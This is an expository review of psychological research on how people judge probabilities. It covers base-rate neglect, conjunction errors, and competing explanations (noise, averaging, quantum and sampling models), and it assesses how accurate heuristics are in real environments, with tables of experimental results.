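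The researchers found the same pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Combining options creates a bet that pays out if the index ends within a certain range on a fixed date, and the price of that bet implies a probability of that happening. Between 1996 and 2018, these probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before the date, and too little afterwards.

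The market data cannot show why this happens. Prices depend on who is trading, and speculation can make them react more than people's beliefs do. Base-rate neglect also produces excess movement. But the data do show that the pattern occurs outside experiments in which online volunteers judge unfamiliar decks of cards. This counts against the expectation that such errors disappear when people judge familiar things with their own money, although the errors in sports betting were small.

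### The same numbers in different stories

Grether's weights describe a person who combines the base rate with the evidence, but many people do not combine them. In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave some people the urn problem above and others a story with the same numbers. In the story, 25% of a city's taxis are green and 75% are blue. A taxi is in a hit-and-run, and a witness who identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time says it was green. The probability that the taxi was green is again 57%, and people earned a bonus for answering within five points of that.

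The average answer to the urn problem was 52%, which looks like slight underreaction, but the answers clustered at 25% (the base rate), 50%, and 80% (the strength of the evidence). In the taxi version, many more people answered about 80%, which made the average too high, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people answered both versions, many switched from the base rate in the urn problem to the witness's accuracy in the taxi problem.

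People who combined the two figures imprecisely would rarely give exactly one of them as their answer, so the clusters support the idea that people answer an easier question instead. Which easier question they answer changes with the story. Bordalo and colleagues compare the answers to the drawing that people see as either a duck or a rabbit, but never as a mixture of the two. In their theory, people attend to one feature of the problem and neglect the others. A feature draws attention if it sharply favours one answer or if the wording makes it prominent.

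They tested this by changing which parts of the problem stood out. When they made the evidence stronger, people paid more attention to it, and more of them ignored the base rate. When they described the evidence as a match between the ball and the urn, like the match between a witness's report and a taxi, people answered the urn problem much as they did the taxi problem. When the question left out the other hypothesis, many people multiplied the base rate by the strength of the evidence, which would give 20% here. Students had made the same mistake with mammograms.

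The theory also covers judgements with no evidence to weigh. A fair coin is as likely to produce six heads as any other particular sequence of six tosses. But people thought all heads was less likely than a mixed sequence, and more so with six tosses than with two. With two tosses, 55% gave the correct answer of 50:50, and with six only 41% did. According to the theory, "all heads" stands out more in the longer sequence and draws attention away from the individual tosses.

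Stronger evidence therefore has opposite effects in different experiments. With cards, people gave strong evidence too little weight, but with urns, strong evidence led more people to neglect the base rate. Augenblick and colleagues also found some neglect with cards when they used three or four decks, which made the green deck less likely at the start. People neglected the base rate after strong cards but not after weak ones. Overall the neglect was slight, with a weight on the base rate of 0.94 to 0.98.

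Kopp had already compared urn and taxi problems in 1988, in a thesis that Gigerenzer helped to supervise, but published the results only in 2025. Forty-eight people each solved 12 problems with varying figures, and saw either a single ball or witness report, or three that agreed. These are the average answers when the problems used probabilities.

| Evidence | Correct answer | Urns | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
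| One ball or witness | 38% | 38% | 60% |
| Three balls or witnesses | 88% | 36% | 72% |

Drawing three balls had no more effect than drawing one. After one ball, only 29% of people gave an answer close to the correct one, even though the average answer, 38%, appeared correct. Another 35% gave the base rate, and 25% gave the strength of the evidence. In the taxi problem, at least 60% gave the witness's accuracy, and almost nobody was right.

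These results count against the view that people reason well in realistic settings, because the realistic story produced fewer correct answers than the urns did. The number of taxis in a city may be a poor guide to which company's drivers cause accidents, so Kopp included the share of hit-and-run drivers in each company in some problems. The answers hardly changed. Stating the figures as relative frequencies did not improve the answers either.

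Kopp's explanation is that people reason as Bayes' theorem requires but have limited attention, so giving more weight to the base rate leaves less for the evidence. The exponents on the two therefore add up to 1, and the split depends on the context. This fits the difference between the urn and taxi problems, but not the effect of more evidence. To match the average answers, the weight on the base rate would have to rise from about 0.58 with one ball to 0.78 with three, although the urns are the same. With a constant weight of 0.58, the model predicts an answer of about 64% after three balls. Kopp acknowledges devising the model after seeing the data and not estimating its parameters.

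### Which information comes last

People might neglect a base rate merely because they usually see it before the evidence. Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, tested this by asking about 1,200 people recruited online to judge whether a project would succeed. In one version, 85% of projects fail, and a test that is right 80% of the time predicts that this one will succeed. In the others, the project starts with an even chance of success, and people get two test results, a prediction of failure from a test that is right 85% of the time and a prediction of success from one that is right 80% of the time. All the versions contain the same information, so the correct chance of success is always 41%.

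| What people learned | Average judged chance of success |
|---|---|
| The base rate, then the 80% test | 64% |
| The 85% test, then the 80% test | 61% |
| The 80% test, then the 85% test | 32% |
| Both tests at once | 42% |

Replacing the base rate with a test made no significant difference, but changing the order of the tests moved the average estimate by almost 30 points. People gave too much weight to whatever came last, although the first result was still on the screen. There was no description to compare with a stereotype, so resemblance cannot be the cause. The order effect fits Juslin's suggestion that people take in one item at a time and adjust a running estimate.

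The 42% for two tests at once does not show that people had started using Bayes' theorem, because simple addition gives a similar answer. Starting at 50%, adding 80 points for the test in favour and subtracting 85 for the test against gives 45%, which is nearly right. When the test in favour is right 85% of the time and the test against is right 95% of the time, the same sum gives 40%, but the correct answer is 23%. People's average answer was 33%. Across six pairs of tests, a rule about halfway between this simple sum and Bayes' theorem best described the average answers.

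However, most people who started from even odds and saw a single test result gave exactly the right answer, even when the test was 95% accurate. This is surprising because people in the card experiment started from the same point and reacted too little to strong evidence. A likely reason is that Agranov and Reshidi stated the strength of the evidence as a percentage, while people in the card experiment had to work it out from figures such as 202 cards out of 337. If imprecise estimates cause the pull towards a default, a stated percentage should remove it. But people who answer the wrong question, as in the taxi problem, by repeating the test's accuracy would also be right here, so the result does not separate the two explanations.

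Agranov and Reshidi also fitted the formula from the card experiment to their own data. The exponent was 0.76 with the cards, but 1.78 when people learned a base rate and then a test result. An exponent above 1 means that people respond too strongly to differences in the strength of evidence, the reverse of the pattern with cards. People's sensitivity to evidence evidently varies between tasks.

*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) offers an explanation for such reversals. In its model, the strength of evidence depends on several features of the situation. People start from what they expect from experience and adjust only partly for each feature, depending on how much attention they pay to it. If they pay too little attention to one feature, they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If they neglect several, they can become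 too sensitive to another feature and overreact to weak and strong evidence alike. Kahneman and Tversky's samples of cards may be an example, since people who overlooked the size of a sample were too impressed by its proportions. The paper reports experiments that support the model. People's starting point in the model is both a default and a shortcut learned from the environment, so the model combines two of the explanations and gives no reason to prefer either.

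Not everyone favours the newest information. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that people misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their earlier opinion, and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals. Missing signals at random fits the noise account, but misreading the contradictory ones does not, because random errors would not favour one side.

### Feedback

If imprecision causes these errors, practice should reduce them, as it did in the card experiment. If people are answering the wrong question, practice may not help, because they do not know they are making a mistake. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023) found that base-rate neglect persisted even when people learned the outcomes of their judgements. According to Agranov and Reshidi, who used the same figures of 85% and 80%, the average answer in that experiment began at around 64% and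 fell only slowly towards the correct 41%. Their own participants learned the outcome after each of 20 rounds and barely improved.

Esponda and colleagues also ran a version in which people did not know the base rate or the accuracy of the test and could learn only from outcomes. These people eventually came closer to the correct answer than those who had the figures. People who have the figures and have settled on the test's accuracy as the answer have little reason to study the outcomes. This result favours the idea that people answer a substitute question over the idea that their judgements are imprecise. It also fits the argument by Hertwig and others that people judge better from experience than from written statistics, though, as with the slideshows of patients, people may just have remembered the outcomes.

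## Whether the errors cancel as the noise account predicts

Someone who misremembers at random and someone who uses a shortcut can give the same biased answer. To tell them apart, Costello and Watts combined several answers from the same person. Their noise model predicts that the errors cancel exactly in certain sums of judgements, and they argue that there would be no reason to expect this if people used heuristics.

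### Sums of biased answers

On the earlier street of 100 households, 30 have a dog, 20 have a cat, 8 have both and 42 have at least one of the two. The addition rule requires

P(dog) + P(cat) − P(both) − P(either) = 30 + 20 − 8 − 42 = 0.

In the noise model, a person who misreads each memory with probability d gives an average estimate of (1 − 2d)P + d for something with a true probability of P. If d is 25%, the estimates are 40% for a dog, 35% for a cat, 29% for both and 46% for either. All four are wrong, but 40 + 35 − 29 − 46 is still 0. The added d cancels because the sum adds two estimates and subtracts two.

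In other sums, some error remains. Every household with a dog either has a cat as well or doesn't, so P(dog, no cat) + P(both) − P(dog) should also be 0. The noisy estimates give 36 + 29 − 40 = 25. This sum adds two ds and subtracts one, so the noise account predicts that it will average d, whatever the two events are. A sum with two ds left over should average 2d.

Costello and Watts argue that heuristics can't explain such cancellation, because the errors in four separate judgements would have to match precisely, and only a procedure that already contained the addition rule could make them match.

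### The weather in Ireland

They first tested this with 83 students in Dublin, who judged how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. For each of 12 pairs, such as cloudy and frosty, the students judged each kind of weather, the combination ("cloudy and frosty") and the alternative ("cloudy or frosty"). Students wrongly rated the combination as more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases, and the alternative as less likely than one of its parts in 51%. Yet the sum that should be zero averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, and it was not noticeably higher or lower for students who made many of these mistakes.

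The prediction holds only for averages. The individual sums had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a typical student's answers about a typical pair broke the addition rule badly.

A second experiment, with 66 students and nine pairs, added questions such as "cold and not windy". This made it possible to calculate eight different sums.

| Sum of judgements | Noise model | Published average |
|---|---|---|
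| 1. A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | −3.9 |
| 2. A + (B, not A) − B − (A, not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| 3. A + (B, not A) − (A or B) | d | 25.4 |
| 4. B + (A, not B) − (A or B) | d | 22.5 |
| 5. (A, not B) + (A and B) − A | d | 26.5 |
| 6. (B, not A) + (A and B) − B | d | 26.2 |
| 7. (A, not B) + (B, not A) + (A and B) − (A or B) | 2d | 48.7 |
| 8. (A, not B) + (B, not A) + 2 × (A and B) − A − B | 2d | 52.7 |

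The averages closely match the noise account's predictions, with two near 0, four near 25 and two near 50, but part of this match follows from arithmetic. Whatever answers people give, sum 7 equals sum 4 plus sum 6, and sum 8 equals sum 5 plus sum 6. If the four middle sums are similar, the last two must be about twice as large.

The same arithmetic shows that two of the published figures are wrong. Sum 2 should be −0.3 (sum 6 minus sum 5), not 3.8, and sum 3 should be 22.2 (sum 7 minus sum 5), not 25.4. Costello and Watts pooled the first two sums and reported an average of −0.01. Correcting sum 2 changes that average to about −2, which is further from zero but still small on a 100-point scale.

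The averages also hide large differences between pairs of events. Costello, Watts and Fisher give the sums for each pair in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*. Apart from one figure affected by the slip, the sums that should all equal d range from 11 to 43 points. For cloudy and rainy weather alone, the four sums are 13, 35, 43 and 20. With 66 people, chance would typically move each sum by 3 or 4 points, far too little to explain these differences. The simplest version of the noise model, with one error rate for everything, gets the overall averages about right but not the sums for individual pairs.

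### Other procedures with the same sums

The Bayesian Sampler gives the same average answers as the noise model for single events and combinations, so it predicts the same sums. The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice on a frosty day. *A model of conditional probability judgment* (Costello and Watts, 2016) extended the noise model to cover these. Zhu and colleagues ran two experiments on these judgements, and the Bayesian Sampler came closer to people's average answers. Which model better matched the spread of individual answers depended on how many samples Zhu and colleagues assumed people draw.

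Averaging is a more serious rival, because it breaks the rules of probability and still passes the test. Suppose that someone estimates "A and B" as 0.8 times the smaller probability plus 0.2 times the larger, and estimates "A or B" with the weights the other way round, 0.2 times the smaller plus 0.8 times the larger. If a is the smaller and b the larger, the two estimates together are

(0.8a + 0.2b) + (0.2a + 0.8b) = a + b.

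The sum a + b − (A and B) − (A or B) is then exactly 0 for every pair. Any other weights would give the same result, provided the two rules mirror each other. Someone using such rules would satisfy the addition rule even if they had never heard of it.

The other sums also follow the right pattern. The table compares the noisy person with one who knows that 30% of households have a dog and 20% have a cat, and who estimates every combination by averaging. For example, this person estimates "dog and no cat" by averaging 30% and 80%.

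| Sum | Noise model, d = 25% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Dog + cat − both − either | 0 | 0 |
| Dog + (cat, no dog) − cat − (dog, no cat) | 0 | 0 |
| (Dog, no cat) + both − dog | 25 | 32 |
| (Cat, no dog) + both − cat | 25 | 32 |
| (Dog, no cat) + (cat, no dog) + both − either | 50 | 64 |

Averaging also predicts the cancellation, so the argument that only a person who follows the addition rule could produce it fails. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, also find it hard to see how a heuristic could predict the cancellation. Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, acknowledge that averaging makes the first sum zero.

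The noise model predicts the same leftover error for every pair of events. Averaging predicts an error of 20 points plus 0.6 times the distance from the more extreme of the two probabilities to 0 or 100, whichever is closer. In the example that distance is 20 points, so the leftover error is 32. It would be 50 for two events that each have a 50% chance. But averaging also requires the four middle sums to be equal within each pair, and for cloudy and rainy weather they were 13, 35, 43 and 20. Neither procedure fits as it stands. Averaging ignores any connection between the two events, which may matter for cloud and rain.

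Costello and Watts have one result that the averaging rule can't explain. If people misread combinations slightly more often than single events, the first sum should be a little above zero when both events are common and a little below zero when both are rare. In the first weather experiment, among the students who estimated numbers of days, the sum was 9 points for cold and windy weather and −7 for frosty and thundery weather. Across all the pairs and both ways of asking, it had the predicted sign in 19 of 24 cases. The mirrored averaging rule predicts zero every time. Giving the two probabilities unequal weights would not explain the result either, because the sum would then depend on the gap between them, and the students thought cold and windy days almost equally common.

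The sizes of the sums fit the noise account less well than their signs do. The extra error that Costello and Watts estimate from other experiments would produce a sum of only about 2 to 4 points for cold and windy weather. But with about 41 students in each group, the average for a single pair could easily be 4 points off by chance.

### Whether noisier people make more mistakes

If the noise model is right, people with noisier memories should commit the conjunction fallacy more often. If people instead judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, those with noisier memories should commit it less often, because averaging itself produces the fallacy and random error can only hide it.

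Costello and Watts used the sums in the second weather experiment to estimate d for each student. Students with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. For the matching mistake with "or", the correlation was 0.43.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures come from the same answers. A student's d is high when the estimates for combinations are high compared with those for single events, and a conjunction fallacy is an estimate for a combination that is higher than the estimate for one of its events. Anyone who overrates combinations, for whatever reason, will score high on both. If people judged combinations by averaging the probabilities of the single events, those who gave more weight to the larger probability would have both a higher d and more fallacies, even if everyone's answers were equally noisy.

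A better measure of random error is how much people's answers change when they answer the same question twice. In a 2009 study by Nilsson, Juslin and others, participants judged whether countries had more than 6,230,780 inhabitants, the median in a list of 188 countries, and gave their confidence in steps of ten percentage points. They also judged combinations, such as whether two countries both had more, and then answered every question again. Averaging each person's two answers, which removes some of the random error, made the conjunction fallacy more common, as one would expect if random error had been hiding it.

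Costello and Watts replied that rounding could explain this. If people answer in steps of ten points, a combination and one of its parts often get the same number, and a tie does not count as a fallacy. Averaging two answers gives a finer scale, so there are fewer ties and more fallacies. In their simulation of the experiment, participants followed the noise model with d at 25% and rounded their answers to the nearest ten. These simulated participants committed the fallacy in 16% of single answers and 19% of averaged ones, so the experiment does not settle the question. If people gave finer answers, the noise model would predict no increase, while the averaging account still would.

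### Combinations that people rate too high

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, agree with Costello and Watts that the conjunction fallacy is real and that people's degrees of confidence ought to obey the rules of probability. One of their two objections is to the phrase "surprisingly rational". They point out that even if random error explains the fallacy, the judgements are still systematically biased.

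Costello and Watts answer that a process can be rational even if its results are not. No process that relies on unreliable memories can always be right, so they call a process rational if its answers get closer to the correct ones as memory errors shrink, and match them when there are none. By this test counting is rational and averaging is not, since someone who averages would still make the same mistake with a perfect memory. This seems a reasonable use of the word, but it only helps if people do count.

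Crupi and Tentori also object that experiments contradict the explanation. Tentori's group found in 2013 that support matters more than probability. Costello and colleagues reply that their model is "at least potentially consistent" with this finding, because some reasonable error rates reproduce it. So the result doesn't rule the model out, but the model did not predict it.

The original version of the noise model also conflicted with its authors' own data. It does not allow the average estimate for a combination to exceed the average estimate for either of its parts, but in the first weather experiment it did so for eight of the 12 pairs. For example, students on average put the chance of sleet at 24% and the chance of a day that was both cloudy and sleety at 37%.

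Costello and Watts therefore added extra error for combinations, and found independent signs of it in two experiments by Zhao, Shah and Osherson. People in these experiments viewed sets of coloured shapes and estimated, for example, the share that were red or the share that were red squares. Their estimates were typically 3 points off for single features and 8 points off for combinations. They also disagreed more about combinations.

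One result doesn't fit the noise account, though. When the true share of a combination was 40%, people's estimates averaged 50% in one experiment and 51% in the other. Random error pulls average estimates towards 50% but can't push them past it, and only pure guessing would bring 40% all the way to 50%. Yet when the true share was 80%, the estimates averaged 80% and 78%, which implies almost no random error. The best-fitting version of the model predicts 42% for the 40% combinations and 75% for the 80% ones.

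The largest test of the extra error used data from a 1996 experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon. They asked people to estimate the probabilities of 29 combinations and their parts across ten situations, including Linda's. Costello and Watts simulated people with an error rate of 5% for single events and 6.5% for combinations. The simulated rates of the conjunction fallacy ranged from 5% to 69% and were on average within 4 percentage points of the real ones. However, Costello and Watts set the true probability of each combination to whichever value allowed by probability theory best matched the real fallacy rate. They say that the model matches these results but does not predict them in detail.

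The average estimates are a harder test because the researchers did not choose anything to match them. The last column of the table applies weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to people's average estimates for the two parts.

| Parts of the combination | Less likely part | Combination: people | Combination: noise simulation | Combination: weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 69% | 70% | 68% | 70% |
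| One likely, one unlikely | 24% | 34% | 25% | 34% |
| Both unlikely | 16% | 12% | 16% | 19% |

When one part is likely and the other unlikely, as in Linda's case, averaging their probabilities matches people's estimates almost exactly, while the noise simulation is 9 points too low. When both parts are unlikely, people rated the combination lower than either part, which an average can never be. Averaging with some random error also implies that at least half of all answers should contain the fallacy, but only 30% did when both parts were unlikely and 37% when both were likely.

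A higher error rate for combinations would not make the noise model fit the results. On average, an estimate can't fall below the error rate, since a person who misreads 10% of memories will count about 10% even for something that never happens. People gave one of the unlikely combinations 8% on average, so the error rate for combinations can't be above 8%. With that rate, the average estimate for the mixed combinations could reach 28% at most, but people said 34%. Costello and Watts expect the error rate to rise with complexity, so they could reply that it differs between combinations. But if it can differ freely, few results could contradict the model.

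Neither procedure explains why people sometimes rate a combination as more probable than both of its parts. People did this in 9% of cases overall and in 19% of cases where both parts were likely, compared with 1.5% and 3% for the simulated people.

The noise and averaging accounts both reject Kahneman and Tversky's explanation that the conjunction fallacy comes from judging by resemblance. Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen reported in 1991 that the fallacy is just as common when the two halves of a statement concern different people, as in "Linda is active in the feminist movement and Bill plays jazz for a hobby", a combination that no one person can resemble. It was also as common for questions about aliens on imaginary planets, about whom people had no stereotypes, if the parts were as probable as in the usual problems. Costello and Watts take this as evidence against representativeness.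 People may still use resemblance to judge whether Linda is a feminist, but they do not seem to use it to combine two probabilities.

### Judgements that change the next one

A third group replaces the ordinary rules of probability with those of quantum theory. The psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and his colleagues borrow only the mathematics, mainly because it can represent how considering one question changes the answer to the next.

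In their model, a person's view of Linda is an arrow of length 1, and each statement about her is a line. To judge a statement, the person projects the arrow onto its line, and the squared length of the projection is the probability. In an invented example, the line for "feminist" is 20 degrees from the arrow and the line for "bank teller" is 80 degrees from it on the same side.

1. The probability of "feminist" is cos² 20°, or 88%.
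2. The probability of "bank teller" is cos² 80°, or 3%.
3. For "feminist bank teller", the person considers the likelier statement first, and this moves the arrow onto the "feminist" line. From there the "bank teller" line is only 60 degrees away, so the probability of both is 0.88 × cos² 60°, or 22%.

"Feminist bank teller" gets 22% and "bank teller" only 3%, so the person commits the conjunction fallacy. Someone who has already thought of Linda as a feminist finds it easier to imagine her working in a bank. The effect arises only for statements that people can't consider at the same time, for instance because each calls for different background knowledge. Otherwise the model reduces to ordinary probability.

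Costello, Watts and Fisher saw that this model makes different predictions about the sums. For the statement that a person considers second, sums 4 and 6 in the table of weather results must be equal in size and opposite in sign, like the −28 and 28 in the example. Sum 7 and the corresponding sums for the statement considered first must be 0. In the noise model, all these sums are positive.

In the weather experiment, the averages of all five sums were positive for each of the nine pairs of events, making 45 positive averages. Costello and colleagues then asked 19 students about pairs of future events in which one might cause the other, such as a rise in cigarette taxes in 2014 and a fall in smoking in 2015. All 30 averages were also positive, and the sums that the noise account predicts will equal 2d were about double the others.

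In the quantum model, people consider a cause before its effect, so they might rate the combination above the effect but should hardly ever rate it above the cause. The students rated it above the cause in 34% of cases and above the effect in 30%. In another experiment, 85 Americans ranked statements about people such as Michael, who regularly eats a pint of ice cream for dessert and may become overweight. They ranked the combination above the cause in 18% of cases and above the effect in 13%. Among answers from people who thought the cause was strong, both figures were 17%.

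These results are strong evidence against the quantum model in this form. Adding random error to the model wouldn't help much, because the fallacy was at least as common in cases where the model implies it can't occur. Sum 7 has to be zero only if people always consider the two events in the same order, so the result for that sum might not count against a version in which the order varies. But the results don't favour noise over averaging, because averaging with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 also makes all these sums positive.

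Costello and Watts also object that only the observed errors suggest that quantum effects play a part in judgement, whereas every brain is subject to random error. That is a little unfair, because the quantum model has successes elsewhere. When surveys ask two yes-or-no questions, the answers can depend on which comes first. The quantum model predicts that the share of people who give the same answer to both questions stays the same in either order, and Costello and colleagues accept that this holds very reliably. The basic noise model does not explain why the order would matter at all. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues have also defended their account of the conjunction fallacy against Tentori's.

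Busemeyer no longer relies on the quantum rules alone. He, Huang and colleagues combine quantum and ordinary probability in a single model, and add a process of drawing samples one after another that turns a person's private sense of a probability into the number they report. They compared this model with the Bayesian Sampler on one of the largest sets of probability judgements collected so far, and argue that theirs is more accurate. Since the model has several new parts, its success would not show that the quantum rules are the reason for its accuracy.

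Huang and colleagues also unexpectedly found that people systematically overestimated probabilities. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian Sampler can produce a general overestimate, because in both the average estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. If people overestimate both, the errors don't cancel even in this simple sum.

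## How accurate the shortcuts are in real environments

How often a judgement is right matters more to someone who has to act on it than how it came about. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to make the heuristics give wrong answers, so the problems cannot show how often the heuristics are right. A researcher who picks the cases can give almost any shortcut a score near zero or near 100%. Egon Brunswik recognised this difficulty in the 1950s and asked psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

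### Judging by resemblance

In a test Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1974, judging by resemblance gave the right answer only 10% of the time. People saw three bar charts in a row. Some said whether the middle chart looked more like the left one or the right one. Others treated the middle chart as a sample and said which of the outer two was its more likely source. In every set, one outer chart had its bars in the same order of height as the middle chart but was the less likely source. In both tasks, people mostly went by the order of the bars.

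Read and Grushka-Cockayne (2011), in *The similarity heuristic*, asked the same question about randomly drawn cases. A computer filled two populations with rectangles in three colours. A die roll chose one of the populations, with five faces assigned to one and the sixth to the other, and the computer drew 25 rectangles from it. Eighty people at the London School of Economics judged which population the sample resembled more, and another 80 guessed which one it came from.

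| Way of choosing the population | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always name the one with five faces of the die | 83% |
| One person's rating of resemblance | 86% |
| The average rating of 20 people | 92% |
| The population that makes the sample more probable | 94% |
| Bayes' theorem | 97% |

Judging by resemblance was very accurate, although one person's rating beat the crude rule in the first row by only three points. The people who guessed the source were also right 86% of the time, whether or not they knew about the die. Those who knew about it favoured the likelier population, but they did so just as strongly when the sample clearly resembled one population as when it resembled both equally. The die should have counted most when the sample resembled both equally.

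In both experiments people's choices followed resemblance about equally closely. The gap between 10% and 92% comes from the cases.

Read and Grushka-Cockayne did not pick their cases to make a point, so their sample is fairer, but it comes from an artificial environment. Two random populations usually differ so much that a sample of 25 rectangles points strongly to one of them. Participants could also see both populations on the screen, so they could not have a false picture of either. Even when the die favours one population by 5 to 1, someone who judges resemblance perfectly chooses the less likely population only if the sample favours the other by less than 5 to 1.

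Two birds illustrate when this is likely to happen. A huge white bird with a long curved neck and webbed feet is a swan, even in a dry place where nobody expects one, because nothing else there looks like it. But a bird that looks slightly more like an ivory-billed woodpecker than a common pileated woodpecker is almost certainly a pileated one, because the two look almost the same and the last definite sighting of an ivory-bill was in 1944. Read and Grushka-Cockayne suggest that most everyday cases are like the swan. They may be right, but they did not count everyday cases. The Tom W. problem is closer to the woodpecker, because his description is unreliable and the possible fields include both large and small ones.

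### Letters

People wrongly thought that K, L, N, R and V were more common at the start of English words than in third place. Those five are exceptions, since 12 of the 20 consonants are more common at the start. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, asked German speakers about 13 letters, including vowels, and compared first place with second.

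The first step was to measure availability, or how easily words come to mind. One group had ten seconds to write down as many words as they could with a given letter in first or second place, and another group named one such word as fast as possible. On both measures, no letter had words that came to mind more easily when it was in second place than when it was in first. People who judged frequency by ease of recall should therefore never have said that a letter was more common in second place.

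Their judgements followed the true frequencies instead. In one of the three studies, 390 students judged one letter each. C, R, N and L are all more common in second place than in first, and none of the typical estimates put them more often in first place. However, the estimates were too close to 50%. Among German words with R in first or second place, about 20% have it first. Typical estimates were shifted between half and 70% of the way from the true figure to 50%, which for R would give an estimate of 35% to 41%. The noise model predicts a shift of half the distance when people misread a quarter of their memories.

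Asking people to list words before making their estimates should have encouraged them to judge by recall. It raised the estimates for first place a little but left the order of the letters unchanged.

The original result also holds up. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities, gave Tversky and Kahneman's task to about 2,900 people, who again thought the letters were more common in first place. An earlier English study by Peter White added five consonants that are more common in first place. People got all five right, and they also correctly put N, R and V in third place. Gigerenzer overlooked both studies when he wrote in 2024 that the German study was the only attempt to replicate the task.

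So people misjudge some exceptional letters but are roughly right about the alphabet as a whole. The German study has a fairer sample of letters, and it undermines the use of the original finding as evidence that people generally judge frequency badly. It cannot overturn the finding itself, because it used another language and another position in the word.

### Causes of death

In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans which of two causes of death was more common, and how many people each killed. The answers became standard evidence for availability. People seemed to overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Motor accidents killed about 1.5 times as many people as diabetes, but students on average put the ratio at about 350.

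People in that study still picked the more common cause in 74% of the pairs. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the study in Germany and added two lists not compiled by psychologists, one of types of cancer and one of the infectious diseases that German doctors must report. They drew ten diseases at random from each list and asked about every pair within it.

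The last two columns of the table show how closely the order of the true figures matched two things that might come to mind: the number of cases other volunteers recalled among their family, friends and acquaintances, and the number of mentions in a large archive of German newspapers. A correlation of 1 would mean the order was identical.

| List | Typical ratio of commoner to rarer | Correct choices | Match with recalled cases | Match with press mentions |
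|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of death from 1978 | 11 to 1 | 71% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Cancers | 3.5 to 1 | 68% | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Infections | 72 to 1 | 81% | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Most people chose correctly once one risk was about ten times as common as the other. The share of correct choices therefore depends heavily on how much the two risks in each pair differ in frequency, and 81% on infections is less impressive than 68% on cancers. In a second study with the same two lists, the scores fell to 63% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

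Hertwig and colleagues compared four explanations of these choices. The best two did about equally well. One is that people count cases among their acquaintances, which is a form of availability that usually leads to the right answer. The other is that people keep a rough record of how common each risk is, which random error pulls towards the middle.

Ranking risks was much easier than estimating how many deaths they cause. The typical estimate for diabetes was 400 deaths a year, when the true figure was about 21,800. For suicide, the typical estimate was about 1,600 and the true figure was 11,700.

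The evidence is weaker for the belief that people overestimate how common dramatic deaths are. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched for every study that used the 1978 list and found two, one German and one Swiss, that also measured media coverage. In all three countries the media covered dramatic deaths far more than their numbers justify, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the American data. Across the three studies, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet deaths by about 7 to 1. Most of the other studies, which collected estimates without measuring media coverage, did not show the distortion either.

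Cases among people's acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three countries, while media coverage did so only in the American study. People may therefore discount examples they know only from the news, which Tversky and Kahneman's description of the heuristic does not account for. Pachur's test used the order of the risks, not the size of the estimates, so it could have missed subtler distortions.

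In these data, people also overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Gigerenzer attributes this to random error, because the pattern reverses when causes are grouped by estimated rather than actual deaths. In the German data, causes that people estimated at 10 to 100 deaths a year actually killed about 50 to 500 people.

Both patterns are real, but they apply to different questions. A health official who wants to know how common the public thinks a rare disease is should expect an overestimate. Someone who has just made a low guess about how many people die from a particular cause should probably raise that guess.

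### Famous names and single reasons

People mostly recognise what others write about, so the match with press mentions also matters for the recognition heuristic. Recognition is a good guide in some fields. Sascha Serwe and Christian Frings found that, in the 2003 Wimbledon men's tournament, picking the player whose name people recognised was right in about 70% of the matches to which the rule applied, roughly as often as the official rankings. Recognition works poorly for judging how common infections are. Nearly everyone has heard of cholera, but Germany had about three cases a year.

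Researchers have tested take-the-best more thoroughly than the other shortcuts. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein ran the first large comparison of it with alternatives, using 20 data sets on subjects from house prices to the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of the objects in a data set, then tested how well it picked the higher-scoring of two objects, both in that half and in the other half. One alternative, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each object and ignores their validity.

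| Method | Correct on the half it learned from | Correct on the other half | Cues used per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |

Take-the-best was the most accurate method on new cases while using less than a third of the information. But it beat regression by only three points, and the organisers, who had also invented the heuristic, made two choices that helped it. They turned every measure into a yes-or-no cue according to whether it lay above the median, which discards detail that regression could have used. They also compared it with ordinary regression, which does badly when it has many cues and few cases, and the smallest data set had only 11 objects.

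Take-the-best's advantage disappeared when Nick Chater and colleagues tested it against stronger methods in 2003. The task was to judge which of two German cities is larger, and the other methods were a neural network, a decision-tree program and a method that compares each new case with remembered ones. Take-the-best did well, but not noticeably better than the others.

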